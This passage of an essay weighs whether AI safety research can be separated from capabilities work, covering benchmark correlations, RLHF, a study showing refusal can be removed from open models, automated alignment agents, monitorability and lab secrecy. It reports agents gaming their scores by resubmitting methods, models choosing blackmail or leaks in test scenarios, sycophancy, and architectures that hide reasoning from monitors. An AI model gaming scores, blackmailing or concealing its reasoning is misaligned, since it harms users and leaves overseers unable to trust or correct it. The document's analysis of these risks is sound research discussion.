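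Finally, Ren and colleagues scored the models on each safety benchmark, with higher scores meaning safer, and calculated the Spearman correlation with the capability score, which compares how the two scores rank the models. It is 100 per cent if the more capable model is always the safer one, −100 per cent if it is always the less safe one, and near zero if the rankings are mostly unrelated. The researchers treated anything below 40 per cent as low. For comparison, the mathematics sections of the SAT and ACT, two American college admission tests, correlate at about 82 per cent.

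These are some of their results for chat models:

| Benchmark or measure | What counts as safe | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| QuALITY | Answering questions about long texts correctly | 88.8% |
| ETHICS | Recognising right and wrong in everyday situations | 82.2% |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 81.2% |
| MT-Bench | Giving answers that people would prefer | 78.7% |
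| Discrim-Eval | Treating groups equally in decisions such as loans | 33.2% |
| RMS calibration error | Being as confident as one's accuracy justifies | 20.1% |
| Human jailbreaks | Refusing harmful requests that use tricks to get round safeguards | −31.4% |
| MACHIAVELLI | Avoiding harm and power-seeking in text adventures | −49.9% |
| Sycophancy | Not simply repeating the user's opinion | −66.8% |
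| WMDP biosecurity | Lacking knowledge useful for biological weapons | −87.5% |

Ren and colleagues found that scores on about half of the safety benchmarks they tested correlated closely with capability. A company could raise its scores on these by training a larger model and then announce that it had made AI safer. The researchers say that Google DeepMind has done something like this with part of a bias test called BBQ. In that part, the text contains the answer, so it mostly measures reading comprehension, and its correlation with capability is 76.8 per cent.

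The results also suggest a difference between knowing what is right and doing it. Capable models did well on ETHICS, which tests moral knowledge, but tended to do worse on MACHIAVELLI and the sycophancy test, which measure behaviour. The result for biological weapons is less surprising, since a model counts as safer on that test if it knows less.

### What the correlations leave open

A correlation across models can mislead someone who wants to judge a single project. Suppose one model gets 90 per cent of its answers right and always gives its confidence as 90 per cent, while another gets 60 per cent right and always gives 60 per cent. The two are equally well calibrated. The Brier score, a common measure of calibration, averages the squared gap between a model's confidence and the outcome, so lower is better. In a simplified form, it gives the first model 0.09 and the second 0.24, so the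 second looks worse calibrated only because it is less accurate. Across chat models, Ren and colleagues found that the Brier score correlated with accuracy at 95.5 per cent.

Suppose the weaker model used to say it was 90 per cent sure of every answer, and a researcher trains it to say 60 per cent instead. Its Brier score improves from 0.33 to 0.24, although it gets the same number of answers right. Her project is almost entirely safety work, even though differences in Brier score between models almost entirely reflect capability. Conversely, a method that makes a model harder to jailbreak might also make it much better at reasoning, even though jailbreak resistance and reasoning ability are only weakly correlated across models.

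To judge a project, researchers therefore have to measure the same model before and after it, much as Hendrycks and Mazeika proposed. Ren and colleagues doubt that researchers would keep doing this. They report that early robustness research used measures that adjusted for general capability, but later researchers gradually stopped using them. They would prefer benchmarks on which general capability alone can't raise a model's score.

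The correlation between safety and capability scores also depends on which models are tested. In *Safety, or Just Capability?*, Wang, Han and colleagues (2026) ran four safety benchmarks for AI agents on up to 22 models from 2024 and 2025. One benchmark, R-Judge, gives a model records of what agents did and asks whether they were unsafe. Among the first nine models, the share of harmless records that a model correctly judged safe had a correlation of 0.85 with its score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge. With 20 models, the correlation fell to 0.16. Ren and colleagues tested 26 chat models, so some of their weaker correlations might also change with a different selection.

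About 53 per cent of R-Judge's records are unsafe, so a program that always answered "unsafe" would get 0.69 on the benchmark's main score, beating five of the 21 models with valid results. A researcher could raise a model's score on such a benchmark without making the model better at recognising danger.

Wang and colleagues also tested whether models would blackmail people or leak information in fictional scenarios. Among 21 models, those that knew more tended to behave worse, with a correlation of −0.44 between knowledge and safety. But OpenAI's o3-mini, which had the best score in a hard science test among 18 of the models, chose blackmail or leaking in only 1 per cent of its decisions, against 85 per cent for the much weaker Mistral-Large. When they expanded the sample to 40 models, the correlation weakened to −0.16. Models with similar knowledge also differed in safety depending on which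 company had built them. This counts against the idea that safety simply comes with capability, though it doesn't prove that the companies' safety work made the difference.

*Beyond the Leaderboard* (2026), a review of how AI agents fail, reports that safety training reduced agents' weaknesses substantially more than would be expected from general gains in capability. Differential progress therefore seems possible, at least on the failures that researchers already test for. That limit is serious, because *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (Yu, Engelmann and colleagues, 2026), a review of 210 safety benchmarks, found that 81 per cent covered only known risks with fixed tests and just two were designed to find dangers nobody had foreseen. Even a benchmark whose scores don't track general capability can reveal little about whether a model would one day escape human control.

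### Reinforcement learning from human feedback

The most disputed case is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model to produce outputs that people rate more highly. People compare pairs of the model's answers and pick the better one. A second model, the reward model, learns to predict their choices. The original model then produces many more answers, and training adjusts it so that its answers score higher with the reward model.

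RLHF began partly as alignment research. Good behaviour is hard to define in a formula, but people can often recognise it. In 2017, Paul Christiano and colleagues at OpenAI and DeepMind used about 900 human comparisons to teach a simulated robot to do a backflip, without writing down what a backflip was. They hoped that people could convey more complicated wishes in the same way.

RLHF also made language models much more useful. After pretraining alone, a model continues whatever text it is given, so it may respond to a question with more questions. RLHF trains it to answer instead. In 2022, OpenAI found that people preferred the answers of a small model trained with RLHF to those of the original GPT-3, which was more than 100 times larger. Later that year, OpenAI used RLHF to train ChatGPT, whose success set off a rush of investment in AI.

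Christiano defended his work on RLHF in *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* in early 2023. He argued that RLHF was the simplest plausible way to align a model, and that researchers had to get it working before they could make much progress on harder problems, such as supervising systems whose actions people can't evaluate. He thought it had sped up AI only a little, because a simpler method, training models on examples of good answers, worked nearly as well at the time, and because companies would have developed RLHF anyway once their models were valuable enough. He also argued that holding it back would have led people to underestimate the models for longer and made the eventual change more abrupt. He did not claim that all later work on RLHF helps alignment.

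Critics answer that even if somebody else would have made a popular chatbot, they might have made it later. If RLHF brought the boom forward by a year, alignment researchers lost a year in which few companies were racing. RLHF's contribution to safety was also harder to see than its contribution to products. Before ChatGPT appeared, Hendrycks and Mazeika had raised a related concern that because users prefer smarter models, training a model on what users prefer can amount to making it smarter. They suggested training models on more lasting human values, such as knowledge and friendship, instead of people's preferences about summaries and code.

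Ren and colleagues' results partly support both sides. They found that some of the best base models did better on MT-Bench than many chat models, which suggests that pretraining often matters more to users than later training. This supports Christiano's view that RLHF added little to what the models could do. But it doesn't measure RLHF's effect on investment, and investors could see a chatbot's appeal more easily than a base model's. People also sometimes blame RLHF for sycophancy, since a model can earn approval by agreeing with the user. RLHF may contribute, but Ren and colleagues found almost the same link between capability and sycophancy in base models, which had not been through RLHF.

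Some defenders go further than Christiano and expect future alignment methods to also make models more useful. They think anyone who avoids every contribution to capabilities will therefore contribute nothing important to alignment. Someone who refuses capabilities work can accept this prediction and still refuse, if they would rather slow both kinds of research while society prepares for AI in other ways. But slowing both would need many people to act together, as would Ellen's call for safety researchers to stay away from the labs.

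Christiano is probably right that companies would soon have found RLHF or something like it, but it is much less clear how long they would have taken or how much alignment researchers would have achieved in the meantime. For someone deciding whether to work on RLHF now, the history matters less than what the job involves. Making a popular assistant slightly more pleasant to use mainly helps the company sell it, whereas studying how a model learns to deceive its raters could help with more dangerous systems.

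### Six questions about a project

Expert 6 in the 80,000 Hours collection thinks that labeling a project "capabilities" at a glance is a poor way to judge whether it does good or harm. Expert 6 would instead ask six questions about the project. Readers can try these questions on RLHF and on an interpretability project.

In 2024, Andy Arditi and colleagues, including Neel Nanda, published *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*. A language model represents text internally as long lists of numbers. The researchers compared these lists for harmful and harmless requests in 13 openly available chat models. In each model, they found a pattern of numbers that largely determined whether it would refuse. Removing the pattern made the models comply with harmful requests, and adding it made them refuse harmless ones.

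| Expert 6's question | RLHF | The refusal study |
|---|---|---|
| Does it directly bring AGI closer? | Probably only a little, since it teaches a model few new facts about the world | Hardly at all, since it changes what a model agrees to do more than what it can do |
| Does it encourage others to invest in AI? | Yes, through the success of ChatGPT | Probably not |
| Does it make later progress more sudden? | Perhaps less sudden, because people saw earlier what models could do | No clear effect |
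| Does it change the risk of misalignment? | It makes models follow instructions better but may teach them to please their raters | Little directly, though it makes misuse of open models easier |
| Does it help alignment research? | Yes, as a basis for methods of supervising stronger models | Yes, by showing how a safeguard works and how it fails |
| How did its authors use or disclose it? | They published it, and companies put it into products | They published it, so both attackers and defenders could use it |

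The answers about RLHF conflict, and the one about investment may outweigh the rest. The refusal study has almost no capabilities externality, but it isn't harmless, because it gave anyone with an open model an easy way to remove its safeguards. Hendrycks and Mazeika's two measurements would miss this unless the safety measurement included misuse. Expert 8 in the same collection argues more generally that even a pure gain in safety can be dangerous, for example if it hides signs of later problems.

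If an alignment project also touches on one of the main obstacles to AGI, Expert 6 advises a worried researcher to discuss it with others first, and expects that going ahead will usually be the right decision. One project that isn't meant to advance capabilities probably adds little to them compared with the many that are. Whether to publish the results is a separate decision. Expert 6 tells students to choose whatever will teach them most, since the vast majority of student projects matter very little. This advice is sensible as long as the project isn't meant to advance capabilities, but a manager at a lab may have more power than the researcher to decide that.

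### AI systems that do alignment research

An engineer who makes a model better at research can now say that the model may use this skill for alignment work. In *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), Anthropic notes that its models already help develop their successors and asks whether these models can help alignment researchers as much.

*Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) gives some evidence that safety work can be separated from capabilities work. In the study, AI agents tried to fix ten faults in small open models, including deception, sycophancy and giving in to jailbreaks. Five agents worked on each fault for up to 48 hours. Each agent read earlier research, proposed a training method, trained the model with it for about 30 minutes and received a score. It then shared its results with the others and tried again.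 The agents could not see the test questions or copy the behaviour of a stronger model.

For all ten faults, the best method reduced the fault on a test that the agents had never worked on. Chen and colleagues also asked 28 people with experience in AI safety for ideas, giving each up to eight hours, and received proposals for seven of the faults. The agents beat the best human idea for all seven, after 6.4 hours on average. Each agent cost about $4 an hour, compared with $150 for a person. The comparison favored the agents, because they could test and improve about 150 methods per fault, while the people had to submit their ideas untested. A lab that wants to fix a known fault may still care more about the price.

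In another experiment, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5 produced training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model. After about 60 hours, the early version scored 65 per cent for alignment on the ten faults, close to the 72 per cent the released version scored.

This research is hard to classify as either safety or capabilities work. Chen and colleagues rejected any method that clearly lowered a model's scores in general knowledge, mathematics or following instructions, but their rule would have accepted a method that raised them. That suits a company that wants its models to be both safe and useful, but a researcher who refuses capabilities work would also want to know whether the scores rose. The tools are probably easy to redirect, too. The agents try to improve whatever score their leaderboard ranks, so if someone replaced the deception tests with mathematics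 tests, the same agents could look for ways to improve models' mathematics.

Chen and colleagues worry that harder alignment failures will show up only when an agent works on a task for days, so each experiment will take much longer than 30 minutes. Alignment could then improve more slowly than capabilities, where feedback is easier to get.

In *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026), Bowkis, Buhl and two colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute explain why feedback differs between safety and capabilities work. Someone who wants a model to be better at programming can train it, test it on programming tasks and try again. Someone who wants to know whether a very powerful model would turn on people can't safely give it the chance, so they have to rely on indirect evidence, such as honesty tests and experiments on weaker models. People may systematically misjudge how much this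 evidence proves. An AI system that does research and was trained on human approval may make exactly the mistakes its reviewers are least likely to notice.

Running many safety tests can create false confidence if the tests share a flaw. Suppose three tests each have a 20 per cent chance of missing a dangerous model. If their errors are independent, the chance that all three miss it is 0.8 per cent. But if one AI system designed all three around the same wrong assumption, they may always fail together, in which case the chance is still 20 per cent. A lab that assumed the errors were independent would then underestimate the chance of missing a dangerous model by a factor of 25.

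Some safety research overlaps with capabilities more directly. *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* (Wen, Qiu and colleagues) reports that AI agents outperformed people at finding ways to train a strong model using only supervision from a weaker one. People may need such methods to supervise systems that know more than they do, but a company could also use them to train stronger models on problems that nobody can mark correctly. Ren and colleagues found that two benchmarks common in this area, QuALITY and the science test GPQA, mostly measured capability. Expert 2 in the 80,000 Hours collection accepts the overlap but tentatively thinks that people worried about catastrophic risk should work on such methods anyway, because a complete solution will need them.

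Making models better at research in general is capabilities work, even if alignment is one of the uses. Building a good test for a rare and dangerous failure has a much better claim to be safety work, because AI research agents have no target to optimize for if a failure has no benchmark.

### Architectures that hide a model's reasoning

Chen and colleagues read their agents' chain of thought, the reasoning that a model writes out as it works, and caught some of them cheating. They found cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts. Most often, an agent resubmitted the same method to try to get a higher score by chance, which one agent described as "just a lottery on a fixed-quality model". The cheating would probably have been harder to detect if the agents had done this reasoning without writing it down. Monitorability is how well humans or other systems can follow a model's reasoning and catch misbehaviour.

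Some new model designs could make this harder. An ordinary transformer, the type of network behind most language models, passes a text through its layers once for each new word (or part of a word) that it writes. A looped transformer passes the text through some of the same layers several times. With 20 layers and four passes, it can do 80 layers' worth of calculation while storing only 20 layers' worth of parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. It may be able to solve harder problems before it writes anything, and nobody can read the intermediate steps of its reasoning as text. People in the field call this hidden reasoning "neuralese".

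Zvi Mowshowitz quotes Mikita Balesni, then a safety researcher at OpenAI, who called avoiding neuralese one of the most important things the industry could do to reduce the risk of extinction. After OpenAI dismissed Balesni and two colleagues, the three published a letter urging the company to keep its most advanced models monitorable. According to Mowshowitz, a research leader at the company told staff that OpenAI "strongly agreed" with their recommendations.

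Work on looped transformers is clearly capabilities work, because it aims to get more capability out of the same number of parameters. But Hendrycks and Mazeika's two measurements could make it look better than it is. A looped model might get higher capability scores than its predecessor and the same safety scores, even though the lab had lost one of its main ways of finding out why the model behaved as it did. Researchers would need to measure monitorability separately.

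More routine work can be harder to judge. An engineer who shortens a model's chain of thought to save money may remove only repetition, or may also remove the sentence that shows the model cheated. A safety researcher who trains a model not to write alarming thoughts may produce one that has the same plans but no longer writes them down. Another might invent a way to read the hidden reasoning of a looped transformer. That would be valuable if the lab was going to use the design anyway, but the lab might also adopt the design because its reasoning can now be read.

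### Where someone who refuses can draw the line

Cheaper pretraining, faster chips and more compute-efficient architectures are clearly capabilities work. Tests for dangerous abilities, monitors for the agents a lab already runs and security against model theft are safety work, because they add little to what a model can do. Work on calibration and jailbreak resistance usually counts as safety work too, as long as researchers check that it hasn't also raised capabilities. Safety work can still help a lab release a model or make money, as its lawyers' work can, but that is a different objection from saying that it makes models more capable.

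RLHF, methods for supervising stronger models, and automated alignment research fall between safety and capabilities work. So do some kinds of robustness and interpretability research, depending on whether the results mainly show how a model works or how to improve it. The name of the team isn't much help in classifying research. Ren and colleagues complain that people tend to treat research as relevant to safety simply because a safety team or a famous safety researcher released it.

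A person can reasonably refuse capabilities work without drawing a sharp line between it and safety work. Someone can refuse to work for a tobacco company, for example, without deciding whether a lorry driver who sometimes carries cigarettes is part of the industry. How much the unclear cases matter depends on the reason for refusing. Someone who cares only about results can judge a mixed job by its likely effects. A person following a rule against taking part could sensibly turn down the doubtful cases too, but would then rule out working on some of the most important alignment research.

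Unclear cases are a practical problem because a good job offer can make almost any project look like safety work. It helps to write down, before an offer arrives, what work one would refuse, and to ask someone with nothing to gain about the doubtful cases. One safety researcher at OpenAI has described a personal pledge that would rule out improving RLHF or helping to turn models into helpful and harmless assistants. He says he has had many opportunities to do such work and has never taken them. The closest he has come is studying what goes wrong when a model learns to exploit the reward model, and he designed that research to explain the failure, not to improve RLHF.

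## Safety researchers who keep capability insights to themselves

A safety researcher who finds a way to make models more capable has to decide whom to tell. Suppose she wants to know whether a model can remember, late in a long conversation, that someone is testing it. She traces how the model retrieves information from earlier text and finds that half of the calculation is unnecessary. A developer who left that half out could train an equally good model for less money. If she publishes the whole study, every developer can use this capabilities externality, including those who do no safety work.

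A safety researcher who discovers a way to make models more capable could keep it from the public but share it with a few safety researchers she trusts. She could keep it from rival labs but give it to her employer, which could then train stronger models. Companies often do this to protect trade secrets, and it slows only their competitors. Or she could keep it from her employer too. Nobody would then use it until someone else discovered it, but she might be in breach of contract, and she would find it hard to ask a colleague whether she was right about its value.

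### Nuclear fission in 1939 and 1940

Physicists argued about the same choice just before the Second World War. Leo Szilard, a Hungarian who had fled the Nazis, began looking in 1933 for a nuclear chain reaction, in which each nucleus that breaks up releases particles that break up others. He feared it would make a terrible bomb possible. As Weart recounts in *Scientists with a secret* (1976), Szilard suggested in 1935 that nuclear physicists should share dangerous results only with colleagues in Britain, America and perhaps one or two other countries. Britain's leading physicists thought the reaction wouldn't work, and secrecy was alien to them.

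In January 1939 Szilard, by then in New York, learned that a uranium nucleus can split when a neutron hits it. If the split released enough new neutrons, he would have his chain reaction. He asked Enrico Fermi, the leading nuclear physicist at Columbia University, to keep research on fission secret, and Fermi answered "Nuts!" Fermi thought being cautious meant playing down an unlikely possibility, while Szilard thought it meant assuming the worst. By mid-March their experiments had shown that fission does release neutrons, and German troops had marched into what was left of Czechoslovakia. Szilard and Edward Teller, another Hungarian refugee, pressed Fermi to hold the results back. He disliked the idea but went along with the majority and asked the *Physical Review* to delay the papers.

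Szilard and his friends proposed that physicists keep submitting papers to journals, which would delay printing them. Laboratories in America, Britain, France and Denmark would exchange manuscripts in the meantime, and the journals could later confirm who had been first. Two leading British physicists supported the plan, as did Niels Bohr, though he doubted it would work. The group also brought in the editor of the *Physical Review*, who saw nearly every important physics paper in the United States, but they still needed the physicists in Paris to agree.

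Frédéric Joliot's team in Paris had already reported in March that fission releases neutrons. Szilard had written to him in February, but only to say that a cable might follow, and none came for weeks. Joliot now had several reasons to refuse. He believed in the international fellowship of scientists, and he doubted that every laboratory would keep to a pact promoted, as far as he knew, by two refugees. If someone else published first, his team might lose the money it needed to develop nuclear power. He expected copies of the manuscripts to reach Germany anyway. A mistaken American news report then led his team to think the secret was already out. In early April he cabled that he would publish.

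On 22 April his team estimated in *Nature* that each fission released between three and four neutrons (the true figure is about 2.5). Many physicists now took the possibility of a chain reaction seriously. Scientists in Germany and Britain alerted their governments, which began to support research on it. The pact failed because one good laboratory stayed outside it, even though Szilard had persuaded almost everyone he approached.

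He had more success the following year. Scientists in the countries at war had stopped publishing on fission, but those in the United States, which was still neutral, had not. Szilard held back his own paper on how to build a reactor, then asked Fermi not to publish a measurement he had made with Herbert Anderson, a graduate student. A reactor of this kind needs a moderator, a material that slows neutrons without absorbing many of them, and Fermi and Anderson had found that carbon, in the form of graphite, absorbs very few. Fermi lost his temper at the request, but George Pegram, the senior physicist who had let the 1939 papers go ahead, eventually asked him to keep the figure secret.

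German scientists later measured carbon, wrongly concluded that it absorbed too many neutrons, and turned to heavy water instead, but they never had enough of it. Weart thinks that if Fermi had published his figure, the course of the war "might conceivably have been changed". Later historians have been more cautious. Mark Walker has argued that German army officials knew impurities could explain the bad result, but judged pure graphite too expensive. Germany also never put anything like the American effort into the project. Fermi's figure would probably have helped its physicists build a reactor, but they would still have been a long way from a bomb. The secrecy also hurt the Allies, because British scientists shared the view of French colleagues who had escaped to England that carbon was unpromising.

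In June 1940 two physicists at Berkeley published the first step towards making plutonium, because they had not seen its connection to fission. Colleagues as far away as Britain protested. Gregory Breit of the University of Wisconsin then persuaded journal editors to send him papers related to fission, and a committee of physicists decided which to hold back. He told the editors that he expected the papers to be printed eventually, with their original dates. Within weeks, and without any government order, American physicists had stopped publishing anything sensitive about fission.

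Breit had a small field, a few journals to deal with and a war that frightened everyone, whereas AI researchers can put a paper online in an afternoon without asking an editor. Szilard also kept working on the chain reaction, unlike Joseph Rotblat, who later left the bomb project. Szilard wanted his own side to be first, but that goal offers little reassurance to someone who thinks a superhuman AI would be deadly whoever built it.

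### The rules at MIRI, Conjecture and Anthropic

In its *2018 Update*, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), then run by Nate Soares, announced that most of its research would be "nondisclosed-by-default". Staff would release a result only if they explicitly decided to, usually because they expected a specific safety benefit. MIRI was looking for basic concepts that would help people build AI they could align, and it could not predict whether these would also help people build stronger AI. Some might resemble interval arithmetic, which gives an upper and a lower bound for a calculation instead of a single number. Interval arithmetic makes a computer's answers more trustworthy but no faster, so a similar concept would be safe to publish. Others might resemble probability theory, which helped people invent the machine learning used to recognise cats in photographs.

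MIRI also hoped that secrecy would speed up its alignment research. Several researchers had noticed that they avoided ideas because they had not yet worked out whether the ideas were dangerous. They reported thinking more freely when everyone knew that nothing would leave the room, because they could decide later whether to share an idea.

Two years later, *2020 updates and strategy* (2020) reported that the undisclosed MIRI research Soares had been most excited about had "largely failed". He did not know whether his team had carried it out badly, the problem was too hard, or the underlying theory was wrong. MIRI began to scale back its alignment research around then, according to *MIRI's 2024 End-of-Year Update*. In 2023 it turned mainly to policy and public communication, hoping for an international agreement to halt progress towards AI smarter than people, according to *MIRI 2024 Mission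 and Strategy Update*. Secrecy may not have caused the failure, since most ambitious research fails. But MIRI described the project only in general terms, so outsiders can't tell which of Soares's explanations is right, or whether any of the work would have been dangerous to publish.

Conjecture, an alignment start-up in London, set out much more detailed rules in its *Internal Infohazard Policy* (2022). The policy covered infohazards, which it defined as information that could bring AGI closer. Staff had to label every project secret, private or public. Only people on a written list could know about a secret project, and ideally nobody else in the company would know it existed. Private information could go to a wider group, such as the staff of another safety organisation. Making it public required the agreement of everyone on the project and a strong majority of trusted outsiders. Anyone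 who leaked on purpose would lose their job, however senior they were.

Conjecture justified these rules with arithmetic. If each of 30 employees has a 99 per cent chance of keeping all the company's secrets, the chance that all 30 do so is 74 per cent. At 95 per cent each it falls to 21 per cent, and at 90 per cent to 4 per cent. Its list of presumed hazards began with code for training networks faster, but also included the fact that Conjecture was interested in a published method for doing so. Most published methods lead nowhere, so a competitor who knew of Conjecture's interest would learn which one was worth trying.

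One reader complained that, apart from this list, Conjecture had explained who decides whether an idea is dangerous but not how to decide. The company planned to review the policy every quarter at a staff meeting. Outsiders can't easily tell how well the policy worked, because they might not notice a leak and can't see what was kept secret.

Anthropic wrote in *Core views on AI safety* (March 2023) that it published safety research but generally did not publish capabilities research, because it did not want to speed up progress. It also tried to be careful about demonstrating what its models could do. It had trained the first version of Claude in spring 2022 and used it for safety research until public models had nearly caught up. Delaying its release was probably a real sacrifice, since OpenAI became famous after releasing ChatGPT that November.

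Anthropic's restraint about releases did not last. In a discussion of *Anthropic's Core Views on AI Safety*, one reader recalled an employee saying that the company wanted to stay close to the front without leading, to avoid speeding up the race. Anthropic has since released some of the strongest models, and competitors can learn what is possible from a new model even if nobody explains how it works.

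Anthropic still keeps many of its methods to itself. Sam McCandlish's defence of the redactions in METR's 2026 study showed that it does so both for commercial reasons and to avoid helping others go faster. A company with either motive would redact much the same passages, so outsiders can't tell how much each motive matters.

### Publishing research on how models work

Anthropic's rule did not cover safety research that other people could use to build better models, and Anthropic had already published some. In 2022 its researchers described induction heads, parts of a transformer that look for an earlier occurrence of the current word and predict whatever followed it. After a page about Leo Szilard, for instance, an induction head helps the model continue "Leo" with "Szilard". The researchers gathered what they called circumstantial evidence that these heads account for most of a model's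 ability to learn from the text in its prompt.

That December, Dan Fu, Tri Dao and colleagues introduced an architecture called H3 in *Hungry Hungry Hippos*. A transformer compares each word with every earlier one, so doubling the length of a text requires about four times as many comparisons. H3 is mainly a state space model, which keeps a compact running summary of the text and needs only about twice the work. Earlier state space models were worse than transformers at language. Fu and colleagues investigated why using two small memory tests, one based on what induction heads do, and designed H3 to pass both.

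*Interpretability Externalities Case Study* presents H3 as a real example of a worry that had until then been mostly theoretical. H3 was also one reason Marius Hobbhahn and Lawrence Chan wrote *Should we publish mechanistic interpretability research?* (2023). (Mechanistic interpretability traces a model's calculation step by step.) They concluded that the answer depends on how easily a result advances alignment compared with capabilities. They advised researchers to publish a result widely if it has little potential to advance capabilities, and otherwise to show it first to a few trusted people and organisations.

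Conjecture's arithmetic applies to such a group too. If a researcher shows a draft to ten people, each with a 95 per cent chance of keeping quiet, the draft has about a 60 per cent chance of staying secret. But even if someone leaks it after a year, developers will have gone without it until then.

A commenter on Hobbhahn and Chan's post thought researchers should hold back only results they strongly suspect will advance capabilities, as physicists did when they saw that fission could lead to a bomb. The commenter would apply this rule to all research and saw no reason for special caution about interpretability. The rule is sensible when people can see the danger, but the two Berkeley physicists had no such suspicion, and someone reading about induction heads in early 2022 would probably not have foreseen H3.

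It is unclear how much H3 owed to the study of induction heads. Its designers drew on the study, but they might have found the same weakness without it, because researchers had been testing networks on similar memory tasks since at least 2014. In 2023 Albert Gu and Tri Dao used the induction test on Mamba, a better-known state space model, mainly to check a design they already had. Mamba succeeded on texts about 4,000 times longer than those it had trained on.

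In the comments on *Interpretability Externalities Case Study*, Chan argued that H3 should change few minds, because no advance of this kind had reached the strongest models. Another commenter replied that interpretability had improved alignment just as rarely, and that more and better papers used it for capabilities than for alignment. Chan's point was fair in 2023, but AI21 Labs and Nvidia have since released language models that combine Mamba layers with attention, the part of a transformer that compares tokens.

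*Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research* gives interpretability more credit for advancing capabilities, using a definition that includes informal analysis. It argues that close study of attention has led to many fundamental improvements in models, and encourages researchers to look for methods that turn analysis into improvements. Most people in the field would welcome such methods, but a researcher who wants to slow AI down has reason to check her results for them before publishing, even if she works on safety.

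### What secrecy costs

Outsiders cannot find mistakes in a result they never see, so a researcher might give up years of credit to hide a method that never worked. MIRI expected to lose useful criticism from visitors and from researchers elsewhere, but thought secrecy was worth that loss. It was less worried about depriving other people of its ideas, because it thought those ideas were still too confused to be of much use.

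Secrecy also leads people to duplicate work. In early 1939, the groups in Paris and New York both carried out much the same difficult experiment. In capabilities research, this duplication is partly intended, because it slows rival labs down. But a researcher who hides a whole study because of one capability insight also wastes alignment researchers' time. She can sometimes leave out the insight and publish the rest. For example, the researcher studying how a model retains a warning could publish her evidence that it does so and leave out the useless calculation.

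MIRI expected secrecy to make recruitment harder, because it used joint research to find out who worked well together. It also expected donors to hesitate if they couldn't see what they were paying for. The concern about donors seems to have been exaggerated, since MIRI received more than $6 million in 2020. But those donors already knew MIRI, and a doctoral student with no publications can't count on such trust. In 1940, Herbert Anderson held back his physics thesis when it was about to go to press. Szilard saw that secrecy was harder on physicists who were not yet established, and proposed paying them extra.

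Someone who withholds a discovery also looks the same as someone who hasn't made one. Breit's plan to print papers later with their original dates was a good answer to this, and a researcher today could leave a dated draft with someone everyone trusts. But she gets the credit only if publishing eventually becomes safe, which may never happen for a method that brings AGI closer. Funders also can't tell whether a result they aren't shown exists.

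These problems are worst for someone who hides a finding from their own employer, as one contributor to the 80,000 Hours collection recommends if the capability advance is large enough. Such a person can't ask the employer for extra pay or safely leave a draft with a colleague. They have to judge the finding's importance alone, then act in meetings as if they didn't know about it. Very few findings are important enough to justify this.

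### "Closed is cooperating"

Expert 5 in the 80,000 Hours collection argues for secrecy by saying "Closed is cooperating. Open is defecting." In game theory, cooperating means giving up an advantage for a result that is better for everyone. That describes an academic who keeps an insight secret, because academics need publications to get jobs. It fits a company less well, because a company that keeps a cheaper training method to itself gives up little and gains a lead over its competitors.

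Secrecy can still slow the field as a whole. Suppose that in one year each of five labs finds a way to halve the cost of training a model. If the five methods are different and can be combined, and the labs publish them, every lab can train the model for a thirty-second of the original cost. If the labs keep their methods secret, each can only halve its own cost. But if all five have found the same method, secrecy slows none of them and only keeps the method from everyone else. People also change labs, as Jacob Coxon did, and they can't entirely forget what they learned at the last one.

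The best reply to Expert 5 is that secrecy also hides progress from people who might want to stop it. If a lab finds a way to make its next model far more capable and tells nobody, legislators have less time to react than if the lab had published. Expert 3 also wants any capabilities research kept private, but accepts such research only from a team that understands the danger and could hold back an unsafe system. Expert 3 expects most teams that promise to stop publishing when it matters to leave "a trail of breadcrumbs" until then, perhaps arguing that they can't hire the best people without publishing.

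In late 2026 the leading American labs publish their models' test scores but say much less about how they achieved them. OpenAI's 2023 report on GPT-4 left out the model's size, design and training method, citing both competition and safety. Other developers have been more open. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek explained how it had trained a model to reason, only months after OpenAI had released a similar model and kept its method secret. Much like Joliot, DeepSeek was capable of making the discovery itself and had not joined the others in keeping quiet.

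A lab can reveal how fast its methods are improving without revealing the methods. METR's November study did something like this for Anthropic, whereas legislators could learn little from the company's chart for investors, which had no numbers. Conjecture might have objected even to METR's numbers, because competitors could see from them how much there was to find. But Anthropic's competitors already know that large gains are possible, and they would have learned little from the numbers alone about how to achieve those gains.

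## Does one researcher's refusal slow AI development?

If a researcher refuses to work on AI capabilities, the lab can give the job to someone else. Replaceability is the extent to which someone else would do the same work. If the researcher is completely replaceable, refusing changes who does the work but not how fast it goes. Keeping an insight secret has a similar weakness, because it delays the insight only until someone else finds it.

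An online appeal, *Do you work at an AI lab?*, asks employees of Anthropic, Google, Meta and other companies to resign at once, and includes a short resignation letter they can copy. One reader, who put the chance that AI will kill everyone above 50 per cent, still advised them to stay. The reader expected a replacement to be "almost as good" at capabilities research but to "care far less" about the risk, and thought worried employees should wait until many of them could press their bosses for a pause, or at least for a large shift of resources to alignment. A defender of the appeal replied that the time for a pause was now, and that in a year or two it might be too late.

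The reader argues that a researcher who leaves will be replaced by someone nearly as good who cares less about the risk. If the replacement is nearly as good, leaving achieves little. Leaving does harm only if the replacement also cares less, and that depends on the lab. Jacob Coxon says people at Anthropic understand the stakes well, so a replacement there might be just as worried as the researcher who left.

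### A worked model

A simple model with invented numbers illustrates how long one researcher's refusal might delay AI development. Suppose a lab has 1,000 equally good researchers, and its rate of progress is proportional to *L*<sup>0.4</sup>, where *L* is the amount of research labour. The exponent is below one because researchers duplicate each other's work and compete for the same chips. Doubling the staff would make progress only 32 per cent faster.

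If a share *x* of the labour leaves and nobody replaces it, the speed falls by 1 − (1 − *x*)<sup>0.4</sup>. One departure out of 1,000 cuts it by 0.04 per cent, so after a year the lab is about 3.5 hours behind where it would have been. If someone 80 per cent as good starts the same day, the lab loses only 42 minutes. If the post stays empty for six months before that person starts, the lab loses about two hours.

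A researcher who does as much work as twenty colleagues accounts for 2 per cent of the lab's labour, and losing that person delays the lab by about three days. Losing 100 average researchers delays it by about 15 days.

By these figures, the reader's advice to stay depends on how much staying raises the chance of a pause. Suppose that staff might one day win a six-month pause. If leaving would delay the lab by 42 minutes, staying for the year produces a larger expected delay as long as it raises the chance of the pause by more than about one in 6,000. If the lab couldn't replace the person at all, the threshold would be one in 1,250, and nobody can reliably judge probabilities this small.

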